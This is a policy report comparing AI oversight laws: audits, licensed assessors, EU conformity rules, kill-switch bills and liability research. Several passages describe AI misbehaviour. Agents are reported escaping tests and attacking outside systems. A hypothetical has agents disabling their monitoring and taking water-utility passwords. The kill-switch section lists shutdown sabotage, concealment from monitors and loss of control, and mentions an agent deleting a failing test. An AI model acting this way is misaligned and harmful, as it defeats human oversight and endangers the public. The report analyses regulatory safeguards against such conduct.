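Most of the audit concerns compliance, but assessing internal controls takes more judgement. For example, an auditor might find that a developer followed its plan all year, but warn that the developer's head of safety had no authority to delay a release.

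The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe and justify the cuts as far as those concerns allow.

The state gets only the redacted copy. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, but DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see it. The legislature exempted any unredacted report in the state's possession from public records requests, so it evidently expected officials might sometimes obtain one. The attorney general could probably demand the full report in a lawsuit, but might not know there was a reason to sue without reading it first.

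#### What happens after a bad report?

The auditor cannot fine the developer or stop a release, but its report of a serious deviation gives the attorney general evidence for a case, because the act penalizes a developer for breaking its own framework as well as for skipping the audit. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, those amounts are 0.2% and 0.6% of revenue, and the percentages are far smaller for the biggest developers.

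Unlike many regulatory laws, the act does not count each day of these violations separately, so its maximum penalties are too low to make the developer in the earlier example take the precaution, and the threat of bad publicity may matter more than the penalties.

### Judging whether the plan is good enough

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, would add a judgement on whether the developer's plan is adequate. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), no AI bill that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. The FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

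The law places more duties on larger developers. To enter a tier, a developer must meet both the revenue and spending figures for that tier, which cover the previous three years.

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | None |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Yearly compliance audit, plus an adequacy assessment at least every six months |

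Every tier would have to publish reports on new models and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.

#### The yearly compliance audit

The compliance audit has nearly the same rules as the Illinois version on auditor independence and the contents of the report, but its scope is narrower. The auditor checks only whether the developer followed its framework. In Illinois the auditor also checks whether the framework covers the required topics and whether the developer published its other reports.

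The bill makes up for this in other ways. The Commerce Department would write minimum requirements for frameworks, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says developers would have to meet them. If a developer redacted a published report, a new Under Secretary for AI Security would receive an unredacted copy. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, but each day counts as a separate violation, so one lasting 100 days could cost $100 million.

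#### Licensed assessors

A very large developer would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department. To get a licence, an applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with new technology. The department would have to find every part of the plan adequate.

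The assessment would work as follows:

1. The developer gives the IVO unredacted records and access to its staff and systems, including information about models that it uses only internally.
2. The IVO sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first.
3. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO how it will respond to any recommendations.
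4. Within another seven days, the IVO gives an opinion on whether that response is adequate.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary its own account, including that opinion.

If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the IVO has seven days to report it. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then issue an emergency order.

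The IVO cannot block a release, and the bill sets no penalty for a developer that answers on time but rejects the recommendations. But the Commerce Department could make rules about when developers must take corrective action. IAPP's *A view from DC* also stressed that an earlier draft relied on private audits after training and gave no agency a veto over a model's release.

#### What counts as adequate?

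Under the bill, precautions are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. The Hand formula instead applies to each further precaution separately.

Suppose the model in the earlier example has benefits worth $1 billion. They outweigh the $100 million of expected harm even without the $40 million precaution. On a literal reading, an IVO could therefore find the developer's plan adequate without the precaution, although skipping it is negligent under the Hand formula. The more useful a model is, the more avoidable danger the bill's test allows. An IVO could still recommend the precaution, and the Commerce Department could require stricter assessments, but the definition does not require either.

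An IVO would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Two honest IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same developer, so the developer would have a reason to hire the more optimistic one.

The main protection against lenient IVOs is that the department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO had verified turned out to lack adequate protection. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives IVOs a reason to recommend too many precautions, which might offset their incentive to be lenient.

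The bill makes licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits, even after a catastrophe, unless a victim has clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without this immunity, few firms would agree to assess a frontier developer, because one mistake could make them liable for billions of dollars. But the immunity also leaves the government almost alone in disciplining IVOs.

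### Assessment before sale in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a company can sell or start using a "high-risk" AI system. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and policing, as well as safety components of products such as medical devices. Under the act, a system's "provider" is usually the company that developed it, but can also be a company that puts its own name on it.

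Despite the formal name, many of these assessments are not independent. A company that makes software for ranking job applicants would assess itself. It would have to:

1. build a system for managing risks, check the quality of its data, and design the software so that it keeps logs and a person can oversee it;
2. write technical documentation that shows how the software meets the act's requirements, including those on accuracy and cybersecurity;
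3. check its own quality management system and documentation against the act;
4. sign a declaration of conformity, add the CE mark that appears on many European products, and register the software in an EU database;
5. monitor the software after sale, report serious incidents and repeat the assessment after a substantial modification.

National authorities can later inspect the documentation and penalize a company whose declaration is wrong, but the declaration may go unchecked by anyone outside the company until then.

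Some systems need an outside check by a "notified body", an organization that a national authority has designated to assess products. A provider of a high-risk biometric system, such as facial recognition, can do its own assessment only if it fully applies official European technical standards or common specifications. Otherwise, a notified body must examine its documentation and quality management. AI in a medical device goes through the existing procedure for such devices, which often involves a notified body.

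Deployers have separate duties. An employer using the ranking software must follow the instructions, put trained people in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell workers and applicants about the system. If the system appears dangerous, the employer must stop using it and alert the provider. A private employer normally does not have to assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights before first use, but public bodies must, and so must private companies using AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

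The act has different rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Their providers must document how they built them and publish a summary of the training data. The act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

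The European Commission can evaluate these providers' models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to a model, including its source code. A voluntary code of practice also calls for outside evaluation in many cases. The providers do not need a yearly audit or permission to release a model. Their duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

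The original act would have applied most of its rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year, partly because the technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly.

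### Colorado's assessments without an auditor

Colorado tried to regulate many of the same uses without requiring a conformity assessment. Its 2024 act required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by those systems, intended or not. The act covered important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care.

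Deployers would have had to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. Each assessment would have covered the system's purpose, data, performance and limitations, the risk of discrimination, and what the deployer was doing to reduce that risk. The attorney general could have asked to see the assessment. A company that followed the act's procedures would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the state could have rebutted that presumption.

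Businesses objected to the act's cost and vague terms, and Governor Jared Polis had signed it with reservations. Legislators first postponed its start from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in April 2026, and the US Justice Department intervened on the company's side. In May 2026 the legislature repealed and replaced the act, so companies never had to carry out the assessments.

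The replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. Developers must give deployers information about a system's intended uses and limitations. Deployers must tell people that they are using the system and, after an unfavourable decision, explain the part it played. People can correct wrong personal data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision. The attorney general enforces the law.

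A rejected job applicant in Colorado may therefore learn more about her own case than she would in New York City, but Colorado's law doesn't require anyone to calculate whether the hiring tool rejects women more often than men.

Even the repealed act did not require an independent audit. In an impact assessment, a company's own staff choose the tests, interpret the results and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They may know the system better than any outsider, and they can change its design before launch. But their employer wants to sell or use the product, and admitting a serious problem could delay the product or help someone sue the company. An auditor can catch a false or careless assessment by rerunning its tests or comparing it with internal records.

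Hiring an outside consultant does not solve this if the company can limit the questions, withhold records or suppress the report. Auditors need access, a standard to apply and protection from pressure to reach a particular result. The EU's self-assessment is more demanding than Colorado's would have been, because the company has to meet detailed requirements before sale, but it still has no independent assessor.

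### Is it worth the cost?

According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), opponents of the Illinois act, including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, argued that its audits were premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. New York had removed an audit requirement from its own frontier law after months of negotiations in which industry was heavily involved. Anthropic and OpenAI, however, endorsed the Illinois bill.

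The NYU center thinks that developers and auditors have enough time to prepare before 2028, and that a legal deadline will encourage firms to develop the missing expertise. This is plausible because few companies will train auditors for a service that nobody has to buy. But the act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and a deadline does not guarantee that these will be good. The center suggests that the state's emergency management agency publish guidance on what an adequate audit involves.

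The companies covered should be able to afford the direct cost. The Frontier Act counts a developer as "large" only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. If a compliance audit cost $5 million a year, three years of audits would cost $15 million, or 1.5% of that minimum. Staff time and delays could cost more. An employer that buys a cheap hiring tool has a much smaller budget, and might abandon the tool if it had to pay for an audit that a frontier developer could easily afford.

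A statement released by the Office of Rep. Obernolte defends the Frontier Act's tiers as a way to spare smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape". Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, also defends them. He compares a compliance audit to checking that a student has answered the essay question. A more demanding audit is like judging whether the essay's argument is sound. That takes much more work, so the bill would require such audits only of the biggest developers.

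King also identifies a gap in the tiers. A research company could spend well over $10 billion before earning much revenue and still not count as very large. If its revenue over three years were $50 million or less, it would not count as large either, and would escape even the compliance audit. King would let either revenue or spending trigger the stricter duties. Another weakness is that the Commerce Department could raise the 10^26 threshold but never lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

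### Who should write the standard?

King supports IVOs mainly because they can change their tests as models change, whereas technical rules written into a statute soon become outdated. The idea resembles the "regulatory markets" that Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed in 2023, in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to achieve them. The EU's delays support part of King's argument, because companies were waiting for official standards that took years to write.

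King expects competition to reward fast, competent IVOs because developers will prefer them. But developers may also prefer IVOs that ask for fewer changes. Competition improves the assessments only if the Commerce Department can recognise a weak IVO and is willing to revoke its licence. The department would need much of the expertise that the bill is meant to draw from the private sector, which may be why King also wants Congress to invest heavily in the government's own AI testing centre.

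The Illinois approach is flexible in a different way, because each developer writes its own framework and can revise it without asking permission. After a material change, the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Coglianese and Lazer warned that a firm writing its own plan may leave out expensive measures. The Illinois penalties add to this problem because a developer can be fined for breaking a specific promise, and so runs less risk if it promises little. The NYU center found that several laboratories already use phrases such as "we may also solicit external expert input". An auditor cannot find that a company broke such a promise, whether or not it consulted outside experts.

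Publication creates some pressure in the other direction, because customers, journalists and rival developers can compare frameworks, and a company that weakens its promises has to explain why. The NYU center wants other states to go further and set substantive standards for an adequate framework. Virginia has taken a smaller step with SB 384, which requires officials to study whether a system of independent verification organizations (IVOs) would work.

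## Who could order an AI system shut down, and what must its developer build?

An auditor can report that a model is dangerous but cannot shut it down. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois don't give officials that power either, or require developers to build a way to shut a model down. California nearly adopted such a requirement in 2024, and two bills in Congress would go further.

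### California's vetoed rule

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It would have required their developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training, the model itself and every modified version, but only as far as the developer controlled them.

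The limit mattered most to developers that publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model, because a developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Open-source developers complained that an earlier draft seemed to require them to do so, and the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, amended it.

SB 1047 would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run such a model. This would have helped if the developer refused to act or had lost control.

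The developer would have decided when to use its shutdown capability. It would have had to set out the conditions for a full shutdown in its safety plan and follow that plan. No official could have ordered a shutdown directly, though the attorney general could have sued and asked a court for an injunction.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not they were put to risky uses. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the published safety plan and the reporting of serious incidents but dropped the shutdown requirement. Developers must explain how they would respond to a critical safety incident, but the planned response need not include a shutdown. SB 53 also requires them to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury.

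Newsom has since changed his mind. After several AI agents escaped from tests and attacked outside systems, he ordered state agencies to recommend how California could require a kill switch (CalMatters, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The recommendations, released on 18 November, would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, which SB 1047 would not have done (Newsroom America, *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards*, 2026). They are not yet a bill, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

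### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would create both a duty to build a shutdown capability and a federal power to order its use. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a company has to comply if it meets all of these conditions:

- it operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, at market prices for cloud computing;
- it offers the system to others through a hosted service or a programming interface;
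- together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

Because the first condition is a cost, a developer could use twice as much computing before the law applied if computing prices halved. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year and could correct for this.

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to issue rules through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The rules would require each company to be able to stop its system from producing output, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. A company that runs its model on its own servers can probably do most of this already. Meeting the rules would be harder for a company whose model also runs inside customers' networks.

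The Secretary would also have to consider milder measures, but could leave them out of the rules. Examples are slowing the system down, limiting its computing power, disabling a single capability such as running code, and moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

#### What counts as an incident

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. The bill lists four kinds:

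- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

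The definition of loss of control is very broad. The bill's examples are serious, such as a system that gets access to its own weights without permission, but a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug is also pursuing a goal nobody intended. An order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so the Secretary could hardly shut down a model for that. The duty to report covered incidents within 15 days has no such limit, so a developer that took it literally might have to file thousands of reports about petty cheating.

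#### The order, the appeal and the fines

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users and confirm that it had obeyed.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The order would have no expiry date.

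The maximum fine would be $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A developer that went a year without a shutdown capability could owe $730 million. In the earlier example, the capability was worth at most about $15 million a year, so even a 2% chance of paying that fine would make building the capability cheaper than going without it.

However, the bill excuses any violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. On a literal reading, a company would owe nothing if a software bug made its kill switch fail during an emergency and it repaired the switch three weeks later. That gives companies little reason to test the switch in advance, and the bill does not expressly require them to.

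### Emergency orders under the Frontier Act

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives text of the Frontier Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model before an incident if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of the kind of mass harm that Illinois's law also covers. The power would apply to all frontier developers, regardless of revenue, and would also cover a model's development and its use inside the company. An order could be limited to certain users or purposes, or last only until the developer adds a particular safeguard.

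The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement. Before issuing it, the Secretary would give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why there was no time. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. To continue the restrictions, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written facts and reasons. A final order would lapse after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding.

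At a hearing, the government would have to share the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define "adequate", and the Secretary or a hearing officer chosen by the Secretary would decide whether the evidence met that standard. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds, but a federal court could set aside a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful.

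Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. A person who did so wilfully could also go to prison for up to 10 years.

Section 8 would not require anyone to build a shutdown capability. A large developer would have to publish a framework that covers its response to critical safety incidents, but smaller frontier developers would not need one. The Secretary could therefore order a developer to stop a model it had no quick way to stop.

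### An emergency under both bills

Suppose a developer earns $3 billion a year from a frontier model that cost $400 million in computing to develop. Hospitals use the model to schedule staff, and a software company uses agents built on it to maintain its customers' servers. On day 0, some of the agents switch off the software that monitors them and obtain passwords to the control systems of several water utilities. Nobody has been hurt by day 1, when a utility alerts the government.

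The table presents the bills as alternatives. In each column, the Secretary orders the developer on day 2 to suspend the agents, and the developer challenges the order on day 4.

| Day | AI Kill Switch Act | Frontier Act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agents' attack on their monitoring is a covered incident | The passwords may create an imminent catastrophic risk |
| 2 | Homeland Security issues an order | Commerce issues a provisional order and explains why it gave no notice |
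| 4 | Developer asks for reconsideration on the last possible day | Developer asks for a hearing, eight days before the deadline |
| 5 | Order continues | Deadline for sending Congress a copy of the order |
| 9 | The request fails if the Secretary has not answered | Order continues |
| 34 | Order continues | Deadline for a decision after the hearing |
| 38 | Order continues | Commerce issues a final order, which the developer can challenge in court |
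| 62 | Last day to go to court | Order continues |
| 128 | Order continues | Final order lapses unless Commerce renews it |

If the developer fixed the flaw on day 14, it could ask the Secretary of Commerce to lift the order and would get an answer by day 28. The Secretary would have to lift it if the danger had passed. Under the Kill Switch bill, the developer's 48 hours to request reconsideration would have ended ten days before the fix. The Secretary of Homeland Security could still lift the order but would not have to.

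If the agents had hidden their actions without obtaining the passwords, the Kill Switch bill would still apply. The Frontier Act probably would not, because hiding does not by itself threaten mass harm. If a laboratory test instead showed that an unreleased model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the Kill Switch bill would not apply, because there would be no covered incident. Under the Frontier Act, however, the Secretary of Commerce could block the model's release if the risk was imminent.

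### Stop buttons and recalls in Europe

The EU's AI Act gives the people who use a high-risk system the means to stop it. The provider must design the system so that the person overseeing it can bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure. For a surgical robot, a safe state might mean holding still, because cutting the power could injure the patient. The requirement is one of the postponed rules for high-risk systems and does not apply yet. It covers a general-purpose model only if somebody builds the model into a high-risk system.

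National authorities have a separate power over high-risk systems on the market. If an authority finds that a system is dangerous and violates the act, it can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within a set period of at most 15 working days. Withdrawal stops further supply. A recall also covers systems that customers already have, and can mean disabling them. If the company does not comply, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country. Other EU countries or the Commission can object, and the Commission then decides whether the restriction or ban was justified. An authority can also act against a system that complies with the act but is still dangerous.

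For general-purpose models, the Commission itself can require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU powers come from product safety law, which deals with faulty goods such as toasters. They work well when a product is on sale and the authority has a few weeks to investigate, but they are too slow when an AI agent is attacking a water utility and somebody has to stop it within minutes.

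### Kill functions in automated trading

Financial markets have dealt with fast automated systems for longer. On 1 August 2012 the American brokerage Knight Capital installed new software on its eight trading servers, but a technician missed one. A disused program on that server started running again and sent erroneous orders. In about 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The company needed an emergency rescue and merged with a competitor the following year.

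Knight's staff were technically able to disconnect the system, but they did not know what was wrong and had no written procedure for deciding when to disconnect it. An internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers malfunction too. The Securities and Exchange Commission later fined Knight $12 million for inadequate risk controls.

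Since January 2018, EU rules have required firms that use automated trading to have a "kill functionality", which lets them immediately cancel all their outstanding orders on every exchange. A firm must know which program or trader sent each order, and its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. It must also be able to shut down a trading program without causing disorder in the market. Exchanges must have their own kill function, which they can use when a regulator suspends a firm.

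In Knight's case, the ability to shut the system down mattered far more than an official order, because the loss was complete before a regulator could have consulted two other agencies. The Kill Switch bill requires developers to have a switch, but they have to use it only if ordered to. SB 1047 was stronger on this point, because it would have made developers decide in advance when they would shut a system down and then follow that plan.

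An AI agent is harder to shut down than a trading program. A trading firm places its orders on a few known exchanges that keep records of them, whereas an AI agent can act through thousands of websites and may copy itself to other computers. Unlike a trading program, it may also try to avoid being switched off. A kill function cannot undo completed trades, just as shutting down an AI agent does not return any data it has stolen.

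### Copies beyond the developer's control

Neither bill deals well with published weights. The Kill Switch bill covers companies that offer a system through a hosted service or something similar, so it would not apply to a company that only publishes weights. An order under the Frontier Act would extend to modified versions of a model and to new models trained substantially on its outputs, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

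Officials might therefore have to intervene somewhere else. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, describes several levels at which someone could stop an AI system, from the chips it runs on to the network connections through which it acts. Each level has its own owner. A cloud company can disconnect a single chip or a whole data centre, and a network operator can block one internet address or many. According to the paper, blocking a criminal's account is fairly simple, but stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several owners to act together.

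Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the electricity to an AI system fast enough. Officials would first have to find the computers. Data centres also have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their connection to the grid. If companies won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is a court order. They criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

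A national kill switch also cannot stop foreign systems. The UK government rejected calls for one in September 2026. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) takes its headline from the objection that a British switch would not protect the country from AI built in the US.

These limits weaken the case for a shutdown order but don't eliminate it. The less harm an order would prevent, the higher the risk must be to justify it. However, the most capable models usually run on servers that their developers own or rent, where an order would work best.

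### Services that depend on the model

A shutdown can be dangerous if hospitals, banks or power companies rely on the model. Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen argue in the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) that the bill is a response to science fiction. An opinion article in CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, argues that a mandatory switch gives attackers a new weakness to exploit. It compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip the US government promoted in the 1990s, which had a built-in way for officials to read messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and the project failed.

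The comparison is only partly fair, because the Clipper Chip gave officials the keys, whereas the Kill Switch bill would leave the company in control of the switch. But a hacker who took over the switch could simultaneously cut off every hospital using the model. A developer can reduce this danger by requiring several people to approve a full shutdown, though that also slows down a legitimate one.

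Milder measures help more. In the invented emergency, an order to suspend the server-maintenance agents would not affect the hospitals' scheduling. If the whole current version of the model were unsafe, the hospitals could switch to an earlier version, but only if the developer had kept it ready and the hospitals had tested it. The bill does not guarantee either. Deployers can protect themselves by keeping a backup from another developer, or staff who can make the schedule by hand.

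### Tests and internal use

The Kill Switch bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The exception makes sense because researchers often try to provoke bad behaviour, and a developer that had to report it every time they succeeded might test less. But some of the most serious incidents of 2026 began in tests, including the attack on Hugging Face. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exception ended when the agents escaped that environment. The developer could reply that the agents were still doing "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

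The bill's coverage of internal use is also uncertain. A company with a successful product would probably have to maintain a shutdown capability for its unreleased models too, because the bill identifies the systems it covers only by their cost. A company that kept its models entirely to itself would not be covered, however dangerous they were. The Frontier Act closes this gap by covering development and internal use. The EU's act mostly exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so its powers are weakest at the stage when models have escaped.

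### Who should hold the power?

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. The two House bills do name decision-makers, but different ones. If Congress passed both as written, they might conflict, because the Frontier Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Homeland Security would then have to justify an order by the past incident alone.

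The bills are less clear about what the switch would shut off. The Kill Switch bill leaves most of the technical detail to later rules. Its sponsors, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, partly answer the objection by offering alternatives to a full shutdown. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a capability to "throttle, suspend, or shut" down AI systems. Lieu says the power is needed to prevent "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

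The Frontier Act better addresses when a shutdown is justified. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office stresses that every order under the act must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. A developer under a Kill Switch order would not get this information and might not know what it had to fix.

Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require advanced models to have a kill switch but would let the companies, rather than the government, decide whether to use it. In September 2026 he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first, as The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)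 reports. Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay.

Kennedy's approach prevents officials from abusing the power, but a company may wait too long to shut down its own product because it would lose revenue and customers. If a politically appointed Secretary makes the decision, an administration could use a vague incident to punish a company that had criticised it, or to help a competitor. Under the Kill Switch bill, it could keep a shutdown order in place until a court intervened.

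That worry is realistic because the government can already restrict models under laws written for other purposes. In June 2026, Commerce Department export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The Frontier Act's expiry dates and hearings would improve on that, but its procedure is compulsory only when the government acts substantially because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration that gave a different reason, such as keeping technology away from foreign rivals, could try to avoid the safeguards by using the older laws.

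## Do liability and audits make products safer?

The best evidence on liability and audits comes from medical devices and factory pollution, because few AI laws have been in force long enough to study. Even there, a rule's effect is hard to measure. Firms that face many lawsuits often had dangerous products already, so a simple comparison could make it look as if lawsuits cause injuries. Researchers therefore track the same firms over time, or study events that exposed only some firms to a rule.

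### Liability and new products

Critics of liability often argue that it discourages firms from developing new products. In 1993 the economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore published an early test of this claim, using data on large American firms in the 1980s. Firms that paid more for liability insurance also spent more on research and development (Galasso and Luo, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, 2024). One explanation is that these firms were designing safer products, though firms with novel products might spend more on both insurance and research anyway. Viscusi and Moore also found that the relationship reversed when liability costs were very high.

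Galasso and Luo found in a 2017 study that after some American states reduced doctors' liability, patenting of medical devices fell in those states compared with others. This was probably because doctors had less reason to want safer equipment.

Liability can do more harm when it falls on a supplier. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied the aftermath of a scandal over jaw implants. The maker went bankrupt, and plaintiffs sued DuPont, which had supplied the material. Large suppliers then stopped selling to makers of permanent implants, because the possible damages were out of proportion to the profits. Innovation in implants fell sharply, but the suppliers patented as many new polymers as before.

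AI has similar supply chains. A developer that earns $50,000 a year from a small medical startup might stop supplying the startup if the developer could owe millions for its mistakes. Megan Garcia's claim that Google supplied a defective component for Character.AI puts Google in roughly DuPont's position, except that Google allegedly had a much closer relationship with Character.AI.

In the 2024 paper, Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020. They matched large groups of lawsuits with the firms' applications to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell new devices. During the litigation, the defendant was about 40% less likely to apply in the product category at issue. Its rivals' applications in that category fell by about half as much. The slowdown did not spread to other kinds of device, and applications recovered from around the second year after the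 litigation ended.

The firms kept patenting throughout, so they may have been holding back new devices until the case was over. A plaintiff can sometimes use a redesign as evidence that the old design was defective, so lawyers advise caution about redesigning a product during a lawsuit. An AI developer that adds age checks to its chatbot after a death runs the same risk. However, the device cases lasted seven years on average, and AI developers replace their models far too often to wait that long, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to how lawsuits would affect AI.

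### Did the lawsuits prevent injuries?

Galasso and Luo also tested whether devices became safer, using reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths that the FDA collects. Devices that firms introduced during litigation had fewer reported injuries and deaths than earlier ones, and devices introduced afterward had fewer still. Injuries and deaths also made up a smaller share of all reports. The wording of the firms' patents suggested the firms were working more on safety.

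The main weakness is that the data do not show how many patients used each device. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 patients had an old hip implant, with 200 reported injuries, and 10,000 had its replacement, with 50. Reported injuries fell, but the injury rate rose from 0.2% to 0.5%. Doctors might also have avoided giving their sickest patients a kind of device that was in the news. The results are encouraging, but they do not prove that lawsuits prevented injuries.

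AI would be easier to study in one respect, because a chatbot developer knows how many people use its product and how often. If the developer also tracked injuries, it could calculate a rate of harm. Outsiders cannot do this unless the developer shares the data.

Access to information also affects who gets sued. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA let makers of certain devices send reports to an unpublished database, which received 5.8 million of them. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits became more likely as public reports accumulated, but that hidden reports made no difference. Liability for AI may therefore depend on whether incident reports become public, because victims may never learn that others suffered the same harm if the reports reach only officials.

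### Could insurers police developers?

An insured firm has less reason to prevent accidents because its insurer pays for them, a problem economists call moral hazard. But this also gives the insurer a reason to demand precautions. It can inspect the firm, charge more if the firm is careless, make the firm pay the first part of any loss, or refuse coverage. Trout examines when these measures prevent more harm than moral hazard causes.

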